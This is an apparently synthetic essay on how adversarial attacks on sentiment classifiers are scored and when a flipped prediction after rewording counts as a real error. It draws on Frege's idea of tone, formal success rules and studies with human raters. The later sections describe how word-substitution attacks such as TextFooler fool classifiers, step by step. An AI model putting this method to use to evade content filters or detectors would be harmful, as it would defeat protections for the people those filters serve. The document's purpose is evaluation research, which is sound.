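# Whether sentiment-preserving paraphrase should count as adversarial success against language models

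## Sentiment, paraphrase and adversarial examples

Sentiment analysis uses a computer to classify the attitude of a text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies apply it to product reviews, and social scientists apply it to social media posts to gauge political mood. An adversarial attack on a sentiment classifier rewords a text until the classifier changes its answer, and researchers usually count that change as a success for the attacker and a fault in the model. This assumes that the correct answer is still the same after the rewording. The assumption is less safe than it looks for sentiment, because a rewording can keep every fact in a text and still shift the attitude towards those facts. It can also replace an emotional word with a flat one without changing the overall attitude. Whether a *sentiment-preserving paraphrase*, a rewording that keeps both the facts and the overall sentiment,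 should count as a successful attack therefore depends on what the rewording kept and what the classifier is supposed to identify.

### From word lists to prompted models

*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of sentiment analysis as a polarity, usually positive, negative or neutral. Some versions of the task also ask how strong the feeling is, or how the writer feels about one aspect of something, such as a phone's battery. The input is text, and the methods for analysing it have changed over the decades.

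The simplest way to measure sentiment is with a list of scored words. In *A new ANEW*, Nielsen (2011) matched the words of Twitter posts against lists that score each word for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Nielsen's own list, *AFINN* (2011), holds 2,477 English words and phrases, all rated by hand from −5 to +5. In the Apache Software Foundation's online copy, "fired" scores −2. No other word in the sentence "The manager fired forty workers" has an entry, so adding the scores gives −2, which is mildly negative. The method ignores grammar, so "Forty workers fired the manager" would score the same.

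For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) used ten paid raters instead of one to score each of more than 9,000 candidate words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 to +4. They kept the roughly 7,500 items whose average differed from zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Great" averaged 3.1, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5. They then added five rules for grammar and emphasis. On tweets, the program matched the pooled judgment of twenty people better than individual raters did, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 against their 0.84. This can happen because the *reference label*, the answer that researchers treat as correct, was itself an average, and individual readers differ from the average. Song and colleagues add that subjective tasks often have no single ground truth among humans, which makes it harder to claim that a rewording left "the"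 sentiment unchanged.

Word lists fail in predictable ways. Hutto and Gilbert point out that "catch" is negative in a sentence about a contract but neutral in one about selling fish, and a plain list gives it the same score in both. Hu and Liu warn in the file containing their list of nearly 6,800 opinion words that a sentence with an opinion word in it does not necessarily express an opinion.

Trained classifiers get their weights from examples instead. Developers collect labelled texts, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shortened this process because it had already learned a good deal about English from unlabelled text. It needed only a second, shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, on labelled reviews. BERT also represents each word according to the words around it, so it can distinguish the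 two senses of "catch". The fine-tuned classifier scores every label and chooses the one with the highest score.

The labels themselves involve choices. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) built their training sets from Yelp reviews, labelling four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative, and leaving out three-star reviews. A classifier trained this way has to label even a neutral sentence, like the one about the forty workers, as positive or negative, and a small change of wording may be enough to change the label.

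A prompted large language model needs no labelled examples. The user gives it an instruction ("Is this text positive, negative or neutral?") and the text, and it replies with a label. How this compares with fine-tuning depends on the task and the age of the model. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues evaluated large models on 26 datasets and found that they did acceptably on simple sentiment classification but worse than smaller fine-tuned models on harder tasks. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), however, only GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-R1-Distill did consistently worse at sentiment than a fine-tuned BERT-like model. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) still treats the question as open, mainly because prompted models do worse when the labels are specific emotions.

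Attacks on prompted models are harder to interpret because the prompt is part of the classifier. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model from 2024, to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%. So if a prompted model changes its answer when a text is reworded, the weakness may lie in the instruction, and an attack that works under one prompt may well fail under another.

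### Why no change to a text is invisible

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer is known. The idea comes from image recognition. In the standard illustration, which Xu and colleagues retell, someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda. People still see a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

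The correct label in the panda case is clear. An attacker can shift thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see, so the picture still shows a panda, and a classifier that labels it otherwise is wrong.

Text offers no such guarantee. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable, because a reader who has both can always see that something changed. Words also can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and an attacker can alter those numbers slightly, but the altered list usually matches no word. Several of the attacks that Xu and colleagues tested deal with this by substituting the nearest real word, and two of them mostly produced incoherent text.

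Even a fluent one-word change can alter a text's correct label. Replacing "good" with "tolerable" seems minor but may turn praise into a complaint, and inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Xu and colleagues therefore require an adversarial text to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally, and keep the original label. Image attacks meet the last two requirements almost automatically. Text attacks would be trivial without the label requirement, since an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim success when the classifier correctly switches to negative.

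Morris and colleagues give a more convincing example. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the prediction of a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The new sentence is slightly odd, but the plural would probably not change any reader's understanding of the reviewer's opinion.

To distinguish such cases from cheating, they propose that anyone presenting an attack should state which conditions its rewrites meet on meaning, grammar, the number of characters that may differ, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. As a rewrite of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails on meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. Which conditions matter depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get a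 plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because its readers know it has been altered and do not care.

Morris and colleagues say that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, but they also give an example in which preserving meaning changes the right answer. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Preserving meaning is therefore a proxy for preserving the answer, and it works only when the answer depends on the part of the meaning that the rewriter kept. Applying this to sentiment requires a closer look at what "meaning" includes.

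### Literal content and tone

The logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) wanted a notation for only the part of a sentence that matters for inference, its "conceptual content", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains. He later used the term "colouring" for much of what the notation leaves out. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, discusses his best-known example. "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, so if one is true, the other is too. A speaker who says "cur" conveys some contempt but does not assert it, so a listener who objects that the animal is a fine one has not shown the sentence to be false.

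Frege's "thought" is roughly the *literal content* of a text, the facts it states. The contempt in "cur" belongs to the text's tone, the attitude it expresses towards those facts. A word or construction that signals such an attitude, as "cur" does, is a *sentiment cue*.

Some colouring has nothing to do with feelings. "M gave document A to N" and its passive version also express the same thought, and Frege noted that a writer may choose between them for reasons of style. Sander separates colourings that communicate something, like the contempt in "cur" or the contrast in "but", from those that do not, and puts the passive in the second group. The linguist Laurence Horn disagrees, holding that the passive hints at the topic of discussion. Sander replies that even if a sentence is only appropriate when its subject is the topic, the speaker is not trying to communicate that it is.

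The distinction between content and colouring is sometimes unclear. It seems possible to believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are. This is a problem for Frege, who also held that expressions with the same sense can replace each other in reports of what people believe. The philosopher David Kaplan has claimed that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted" but not the other way round; on Sander's reading, Frege would have rejected this. The distinction works well enough for most reviews and news sentences, but reported speech needs more care. A paraphraser who changes "The union said the manager fired forty workers" to "The union said the manager let forty workers go" has arguably altered a fact, namely what the union said.

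Philosophers also dispute whether tone is private. Michael Dummett took Frege to explain tone by mental images that no two people can compare. If tone worked like that, averaging people's sentiment ratings would make little sense. Sander argues that Dummett misread Frege and that common usage settles what "cur" conveys, which is the same for every speaker of the language. The ratings behind VADER fit this view only loosely, because Hutto and Gilbert discarded the words on which their raters disagreed most.

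Frege wrote that what is essential "depends on one's purpose", and that someone concerned with the beauties of language may care most about colouring, which doesn't matter to the logician. The makers of a sentiment classifier are closer to that person than to the logician, because much of what they want to detect is what Frege's notation leaves out.

### The forty workers in four versions

Three rewordings of the sentence about the manager show that content and tone can change in different ways. The last column gives the sum of the scores from Nielsen's list.

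| Sentence | Literal content | Tone | AFINN total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager fired forty workers. | the original | plain | −2 |
| Forty workers were fired by the manager. | same | same | −2 |
| The manager let forty workers go. | same | softer | 0 |
| Great, the manager fired forty workers. | same | bitter, on the likeliest reading | +1 |

Even the original has no obvious reference label. It reports an event without evaluating it, so a reader judging the writer's attitude could fairly answer "neutral", while one judging whether the news is good or bad would probably answer "negative". Both are common interpretations of the task, and every rewording has the same ambiguity.

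The passive version is the easy case. Suppose a classifier labels the original "negative" and the passive "neutral". This is a *flip*, a change in the model's answer between the original and the rewrite. Both sentences state the same facts and express the same attitude, even if Horn is right that the passive hints at a topic. One of the two answers must therefore be wrong, however one understands the task, but the flip does not show which. If the reference label is "neutral", the model was wrong about the original and right about the passive.

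"The manager let forty workers go" is a *tone-changing rewrite*, which keeps the literal content but makes the text more positive, more negative or, as here, more neutral. (The phrase could also mean that the manager allowed forty people to go home early, so even the literal content depends on context.) The same flip from "negative" to "neutral" is now much harder to judge. If the task is to find layoffs in the news, or to say whether the event was bad for the workers, nothing relevant has changed and the new answer looks like *over-sensitivity*, a changed answer where the reference label stayed the same. If the task is to measure how harshly the text describes the event, the new answer may be correct. The word-list total rises from −2 to 0 in either case, because the list has no entry for "let" or "go".

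The fourth version adds a positive sentiment cue, and most readers will take the result as a complaint, though an investor who had hoped for cuts might mean it sincerely. If the sentence is ironic, a change from "negative" to "positive" is a mistake. The word list makes this mistake because +3 for "great" outweighs −2 for "fired". A change from "neutral" to "negative" would be correct, since the sentence now shows the writer's attitude. On the same reading, a model that answers "neutral" both times shows *under-sensitivity*, because the reference label changed and its answer did not. If the question were how many people lost their jobs, the answer would be forty in all four versions.

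## The rule that decides whether a changed prediction is a success

Anyone who reports a successful attack has applied a rule to the original text, the rewrite and the model's answer to each. Researchers use several such rules, and they compare the model's second answer with different things. The panda classified as a gibbon is a success under all of them, but the example of the manager who let forty workers go is a success under only some, because of this difference in comparison.

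### A goal and a set of constraints

Morris and colleagues divide the rule into a goal and a set of constraints. An attack starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and searches for a rewrite. The goal concerns only the model's answer to the rewrite, which must be wrong in an untargeted attack and must be a particular answer, such as "positive", in a targeted one. The constraints are pass-or-fail comparisons of the rewrite with the original. The attack succeeds if it reaches the goal and meets every constraint.

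The constraints fall into the four categories introduced earlier: meaning, grammar, overlap (how many characters or word sequences the two texts share) and suspicion. Not every attack is designed to meet all four. An attack that misspells words drops the grammar constraint, and one that paraphrases whole sentences drops the overlap constraint, since a good paraphrase may share few words with its source. The success rate also depends heavily on how strict the constraints are. When Morris and colleagues tightened them for one attack, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

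This scheme doesn't directly check the correct label of the rewritten text. It relies on the constraint on meaning, assuming that a text with the same meaning has the same correct label. Morris and colleagues present their exception, "wherefore" for "why", as hypothetical, but such exceptions are common in sentiment analysis. A person could fairly say that "let forty workers go" preserves the meaning of "fired forty workers", even though the tone has changed.

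The constraint can also fail. One attack in the study turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a success, although most readers would also judge the new wording negative.

### What counting flips assumes

Let f(x) be the model's answer to a text x, and y(x) the reference label. A rewrite x′ exposes a new error only if

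f(x) = y(x) and f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

A changed prediction counts as a success only if the model was right about the original and is wrong about the rewrite, judged by the rewrite's own label. Researchers often use an easier test. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with f(x′), the model's prediction on the changed input.

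| Name of the rule | The rewrite counts if | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the model's two answers |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ y(x) | the original's label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ y(x′) | the rewrite's label |

Only the error-region rule guarantees that the model is wrong about the rewrite. The three rules agree if the model was right about the original text and if texts close to each other always share a label, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". If f(x) = y(x), then a flip means that f(x′) ≠ y(x). To conclude that f(x′) ≠ y(x′), one also needs y(x′) = y(x). Counting every flip as a success therefore assumes that no rewrite changed the right answer. The assumption is reasonable for two pictures that look identical. For a simple family of yes-or-no functions on bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues found that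 the three rules sometimes gave very different measures of robustness.

With only two labels, if a paraphrase changes the correct label, as when "awful" replaces "amazing", a model that was right about the original and changes its prediction is also right about the paraphrase, yet this counts as a successful attack. With three labels, the changed prediction can still be wrong, for instance if the correct label changes from neutral to negative and the model's prediction changes from neutral to positive.

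The obvious reason to use a weaker rule is the cost of labelling. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region rule usually can't be applied because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. An attack may try dozens of rewrites of each text, and no one will pay readers to label them all. But readers only need to label the rewrites that the attack finally reports, which are far fewer.

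Some researchers still define success by a changed prediction alone. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) both define an attack as a change to the input that alters the predicted class, and use an automatic measure of distance to keep the rewrite close to the original. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), had warned that attacks on sentiment analysis must not change the "should-be" output. Few of the works it reviewed had considered this.

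The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an example from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of documentation for a free software library that runs such attacks. The developers attacked a classifier of film reviews with 200 texts. The classifier got 43 of them wrong to begin with, and the software left those alone. It found a flip for 128 of the other 157. The *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a rewrite that changes the answer from right to wrong as the attacker scores it, was therefore 128/157, or 81.5%. Leaving out the 43 takes care of the condition that f(x) = y(x), but not of the rewrite's label. If readers had decided that 40 of the 128 rewrites deserved a different label, only 88 successes would have remained. The *valid success rate*, which counts only successes where people confirm that the right answer did not change,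 would have been 56%. (The 40 is invented. This particular attack misspells words, so the real number may well be small.)

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) make human judgment part of the definition of an adversarial change. They compare the model with a "base classifier", which for images is human vision. A change to the input is adversarial only if the model agreed with people about the original and the change alters the model's label but not theirs. If the model was already wrong about the original, they count an ordinary error.

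Their definition also removes an apparent paradox from earlier theoretical work, which had suggested that a highly accurate classifier could not also be robust. Suggala and colleagues trace the conflict to pairs of inputs that lie close together but have different true labels. A classifier that gets both right has to change its answer over a short distance, and the older definition counts this as fragility. Under their definition the conflict disappears, provided the base classifier is the best possible one for the task. Sentiment tasks have many such pairs, such as sentences that differ only in using "good" or "tolerable". Training a model to resist every flip would teach it to miss that difference.

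### Two ways to be wrong

If the model was right about the original, four things can happen.

| | The model's answer stays | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The reference label stays** | correct | over-sensitivity |
| **The reference label changes** | under-sensitivity | correct, if it changes to the new label |

Whether a changed prediction counts as a success depends on the task, as the example of the forty workers shows. Suppose one model judges whether the wording is positive, negative or neutral, and another extracts the number of people dismissed. Suppose also that readers find the wording of "The manager fired forty workers" negative, find "let go" neutral, and take "Great" as sarcasm. Both models start with the right answer.

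| Rewrite | Right sentiment | If the sentiment answer changes | Right number | If the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty workers were fired by the manager. | negative | over-sensitivity | 40 | over-sensitivity |
| The manager let forty workers go. | neutral | correct, if the new answer is "neutral" | 40 | over-sensitivity |
| Great, the manager fired forty workers. | negative | over-sensitivity | 40 | over-sensitivity |

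The sentiment model should change its answer only for "let forty workers go", and it is under-sensitive if it still answers "negative" there. The extraction model should never change its answer on these sentences, so every change is an error and the simplest scoring rule gives the right result for this task.

It also gives a perfect score to a model that answers "forty" to everything. A rewrite that changes the fact and little else, such as "The manager fired fourteen workers", would expose that model. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks of this type, in which the rewrite has similar content but the opposite meaning and the model's answer stays the same. An attack that searches for flips will never find such a failure, because it keeps going until the answer changes. Paired test sets can find it because they include both kinds of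 rewrite.

### The question put to annotators

The sentiment column in that table depends on which question is asked about each sentence. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) explains that researchers often just ask people whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, and that for many sentences people don't know what to answer and give inconsistent labels. One hard case, "The war has created millions of refugees," is very similar to the example of the forty workers. The speaker reports something terrible without showing any feeling about it. Sarcasm is hard because a person who mocks something may be enjoying it, so their mood is positive while their attitude to the target is negative.

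Mohammad offers two questionnaires. In the short one, annotators choose what kind of language the speaker is using, with a separate option for sarcasm, ridicule and mockery. They are instructed to pick the answer most others would agree with and to ignore whether they share the speaker's views. The longer one has separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the target of the opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people regard the target. If there is no clear opinion about a person or thing, the event itself can be the target. Under this scheme, "Mugabe killed millions during his rule" gets "unknown" for the speaker's emotional state, while "The war has displaced millions" gets "negative" for its effect on most people. Mohammad warns that crowdworkers may find the differences between these questions too subtle.

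Applied to the forty workers, the questions would probably get these answers:

| Question | "fired forty workers" | "let forty workers go" | "Great, … fired forty workers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the speaker's emotional state? | unknown | unknown | negative |
| What kind of language is the speaker using? | negative | neither positive nor negative | sarcasm |
| How do most people regard the event? | negative | negative | negative |

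Suppose a model answers "negative" for "fired" and "neutral" for "let go". Whether those answers are right depends on what the question is about. If it is about the language, both answers are right. If it is about how most people regard the event, the model was too sensitive to wording. If it is about the speaker's state, and "unknown" counts as neutral, the model was wrong about the original, so the rewrite can't count as a successful attack.

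Sentiment labels could also describe readers' own feelings. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 English sentences for the writer's emotion and, separately, for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. The ratings for the reader were further from neutral. On the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, individual ratings also correlated slightly better with the average for the reader (0.74) than for the writer (0.70), although they were further from it in absolute terms. A sentence can therefore be neutral under one question and negative under the other. The answer can also depend on which reader is meant. "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" may be neutral for the journalist who wrote it, but it will affect readers in Rome and Paris differently.

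Datasets differ in whose feelings they label. For *Persona-E²* (2026), 36 people reported how they themselves felt on reading each of 3,111 events. For *CEI* (2026), annotators judged what the speaker most likely felt in a described situation. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) advises developers to decide in advance whether a speaker who gives no sign of emotion counts as neutral or takes on the sentiment of the events described. An attacker who doesn't know which option the developers chose cannot tell which changed predictions are errors.

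Star ratings cause a further difficulty. The label on a Yelp review records what its author thought, but the label on the rewrite has to come from readers, so the two can differ even if the rewording changed nothing. *Toward Automatic Understanding of the Function of Affective Language in Support Groups* (2016) cites a finding by Maks and Vossen that readers' scores were more reliably related to the language of reviews than the authors' own ratings were. Asking readers the same question about both texts is safer than comparing a reader's answer with the author's stars.

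### Four positions on what should count

The simplest rule counts any changed prediction as a success if the facts have stayed the same. TextAttack's page comes close to this when it calls a paraphrase that gets a different prediction a valid adversarial example. The rule is easy to apply, and it suits any task whose answer depends only on the facts, such as counting dismissals. For sentiment tasks, its suitability depends on what "paraphrase" means. A sentiment-preserving paraphrase has the same overall sentiment by definition, so a flip away from a correct answer is a real error. But if a paraphrase only has to preserve the facts, the rule also penalises a model for responding to the difference between "fired" and the milder "let go". Frege's "dog" and "cur" would count as paraphrases too, and a model that detected the contempt in "cur" would be marked wrong.

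Suggala and colleagues instead count a changed prediction as a success only when the correct label for the task stays the same. This rule gives sensible verdicts on all the forty-worker sentences once somebody has specified the question. It needs human labels for the rewrites, and it doesn't measure under-sensitivity, which requires a separate count. A harder problem is that a label can hide how divided the readers were. Suppose that six readers out of ten call the original negative and four call it neutral, and that four call the rewrite negative and six neutral. The majority label has changed, although as few as two readers may have changed their minds. A model that stayed with "negative" would count as under-sensitive, which seems harsh.

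That problem suggests comparing the size of the changes. The model's score should change as much as people's average rating does. If people's average rating rises from −0.6 to −0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1 and the model's score rises from −0.6 to +0.2, the model's score has changed four times as much as it should have. The same comparison shows under-sensitivity when the model's score changes too little. When the task is to extract the number of dismissals, people's answers don't change, so the model's shouldn't either, and the result is the same as before.

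This is probably the fairest standard for small changes of tone, but it is hard to apply. Many classifiers output how confident they are that a review is positive, rather than how positive it is. A model can also meet the standard while being wrong about every text, since one that always rates half a point too low will still shift its ratings by the same amount as people do. And human averages are noisy. In Buechel and Hahn's data, a single rating of the reader's emotion differed from the average by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale of pleasantness. By a rough calculation, two averages of five such ratings will often differ by 0.3 points by chance. Replacing one word may shift the tone by less than that, so a study of small rewordings would need many more raters per sentence.

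The last position starts from the attacker's goal. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise most work on defences for assuming an attacker who receives a random input and may only change it slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable but can crop the picture noticeably. A spammer needs only a message that delivers the advertisement, and doesn't have to start from an existing one. The field's favourite example is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over would be easier.

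According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers limited the size of changes so that they could evaluate a model without asking people to label the altered pictures. If a change is small enough, one can assume that the picture keeps its original label. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation", and the researchers who introduced the size limit meant it as a toy problem. Attacks on text use similarity thresholds for the same purpose, but with less justification, because a small change in wording can be a large change in sentiment.

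Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply a similar criticism to language in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Researchers use adversarial texts to reveal security problems, evaluate models, explain models' decisions and provide extra training data, and Chen and colleagues argue that these purposes need different rules. They regard sentiment analysis as irrelevant to security, yet all eleven attack papers they surveyed tested on it, and only three also used a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech. For security, they rank fooling the detector and preserving the harmful message above fluency and keeping changes small. The property an attack must preserve depends on the task. For example, abusive text must remain abusive, and a fake review must still mislead readers.

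Chen and colleagues had three annotators score pairs of original and altered texts from 0 (the harmful meaning is gone) to 2 (fully intact). BERT-Attack, a method that replaces words, fooled the detector on 57% of texts in one dataset of abusive language and 40% in another, but its rewrites averaged 0.35 out of 2. Most of these apparent successes would therefore have been useless to someone who wanted to abuse people. The researchers suspect that very uncommon replacement words destroyed the message.

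We can also settle some questions about tone by looking at the attacker's aim. If a troll softens an insult until nobody finds it insulting, the filter is right to let the comment through. If a company writes "let go" to hide layoffs from a monitoring service, the text still reports the layoffs, so the attack succeeds if the service misses them.

Most rewording, however, involves no attacker. An editor shortens a sentence, or a program paraphrases it, and the developer wants to know whether the classifier still works. This is evaluation in Chen and colleagues' sense, and it needs the rule about labels because there is no attacker's aim to judge success by. Even when there is an attacker, achieving the aim and causing an error can be different things. Suppose a restaurant owner gets a customer to reword a furious review so that it reads as merely disappointed, and a classifier that scores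 intensity reports a milder complaint. The owner has succeeded without the classifier making a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues treat the attacker's success as the same thing as a labelling error, and they warn that studying adversarial examples may miss what matters for a system's security if an attacker has an easier route that needs no such error. Changing the sentiment is often an easier route against a sentiment classifier.

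## Word substitution attacks and what readers make of them

Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers often attacked sentiment classifiers, mostly BERT-generation models fine-tuned on reviews, by replacing single words with near-synonyms. Language models can now rewrite whole sentences, so an attacker who wants natural-sounding text has little reason to swap words one at a time. Morris and colleagues predicted in 2020 that better paraphrasing models would let researchers look beyond synonyms. The older attacks still matter here because several teams asked people to judge the altered texts and got very different results for what was nominally the same attack.

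### How TextFooler finds a flip

The attack that appears in all of these studies is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, and it works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the right label drops. The words that cause the largest drops go to the top of the list. Very common words such as "the" are left alone.
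2. For the top word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a table that represents each word as a list of numbers. The makers of this table had adjusted it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler discards neighbours that are too distant or that belong to a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text. A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the old and new versions into lists of numbers and scores their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Candidates that score below a threshold drop out.
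4. If any surviving candidate flips the classifier's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that scored as most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and moves on to the next word.

On short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. On the much longer reviews from the film site IMDb, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random instead of using the ranking from the first step, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell only to 68.3%.

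That step also causes trouble in sentiment tasks, because the words that most influence a sentiment classifier are often the ones that express the sentiment. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, ranked words by a classifier's internal weights and noted that words like "awesome" and "bad" tend to rank highest. TextFooler therefore starts with the words whose replacement is most likely to change the reference label as well. Xu, Zhong and colleagues had a related problem with their own attack, which tended to produce texts that the classifier placed firmly in the opposite class. To discourage it from simply reversing the opinion, they trained it to produce texts that the classifier would score as something like 60% positive instead of 100%.

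TextFooler uses no human judgments at any step. Jin and colleagues list an unchanged human judgment among their requirements, but their formal definition of a valid example requires only a changed prediction, as in the prediction-change rule, and a minimum similarity score.

TextFooler's relatives differ mainly in where they get their replacement words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list the settings:

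| Attack | Source of replacement words | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 nearest neighbours in the adjusted word table | distance between the two words |
| PWWS (2019) | synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | none |
| TextFooler (2019) | 50 nearest neighbours in the adjusted word table | word similarity of 0.5, sentence similarity of 0.878 |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's 48 likeliest guesses for a hidden word | sentence similarity of 0.7 at most |
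| BAE (2020) | BERT's suggestions with the original word visible | sentence similarity of 0.936 |

BAE's program compares each new version of a text with the version before the latest swap, so small losses can add up even under a threshold that looks strict. Descriptions of TextFooler also differ on its word threshold. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, while Chiang and Lee, like Morris and colleagues, give it as 0.5.

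### Same meaning or same sentiment

Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to label a sample of 100 Rotten Tomatoes sentences and the versions TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM, an older type of network. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. The judges also rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91.

Morris and colleagues thought "similar" was a poor test of whether a rewrite preserves meaning, because two long reviews that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the verdict. They showed crowdworkers both versions with the differences highlighted and asked how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Each pair received ten ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". The researchers required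 an average of 4. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.41 for IMDb reviews, 3.37 for Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 3.05 for Yelp reviews. The genetic attack's rewrites averaged 2.70.

To match the filters to what people accept, they then asked crowdworkers about pairs of words and pairs of passages, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. The rewrites of IMDb reviews now had an average rating of 4.06, but the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. It fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, where the rating was still just under 4. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Removing it raised success on IMDb to 87.1%, whereas removing the sentence threshold raised it only to 45.0%.

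Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen Rotten Tomatoes reviews in full, and these illustrate what the strict filters remove. With the original settings, TextFooler flipped the classifier's answer on nine of them. One swap changed a story "powerful enough" to keep the screen sizzling into one "pompous enough" to do so, and the classifier switched from positive to negative, as many readers would. Another replaced "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film", which barely changes the opinion. The strict settings blocked both, and only one flip survived, in which "some clever bits" became "some clever traits". The classifier's initial confidence was 61% on that review and at least 84% on the other nine. Ten reviews are weak evidence, but they suggest that mild changes of wording mainly flip answers in which the classifier already had low confidence.

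Disagreement among the judges also weakens the meaning ratings. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most popular of the five options. A score of 3.41 could therefore reflect many outright acceptances and many outright rejections.

A low score for meaning doesn't show that the classifier was right to change its answer. An attack on a film review can damage the plot summary, the names or individual judgments without changing whether the review is favorable overall. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked readers about sentiment instead of meaning.

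Mozes and colleagues used four programs to attack a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDb reviews. They also had 43 crowdworkers attack the same reviews by hand. The crowdworkers could replace words but not add or delete them, and they saw the classifier's new score after every change. In a practice round with no restrictions on word choice, they flipped the classifier's label on 86% of reviews. Once they had to keep the meaning and the grammar intact, this fell to 48.8%. People who had not taken part in the attacks then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 5. Mozes and colleagues counted the sentiment as preserved if the average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the review's original label.

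The valid success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept their original sentiment. It is about 92% for TextFooler (0.994 × 0.93) and about 28% for the human attackers (0.488 × 0.58).

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO (another word-swapping program) | 100% | 82% | 82% |
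| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

People did worst at keeping the sentiment, which is odd because they were the only attackers who could understand the reviews. Their successful rewrites moved the average rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler's. The most likely explanation is that they had fewer tries. People used about 11 queries to the classifier for each successful, sentiment-preserving rewrite, while TextFooler used about 515. Someone who has to fool a classifier in a few attempts may well choose a word that changes the opinion.

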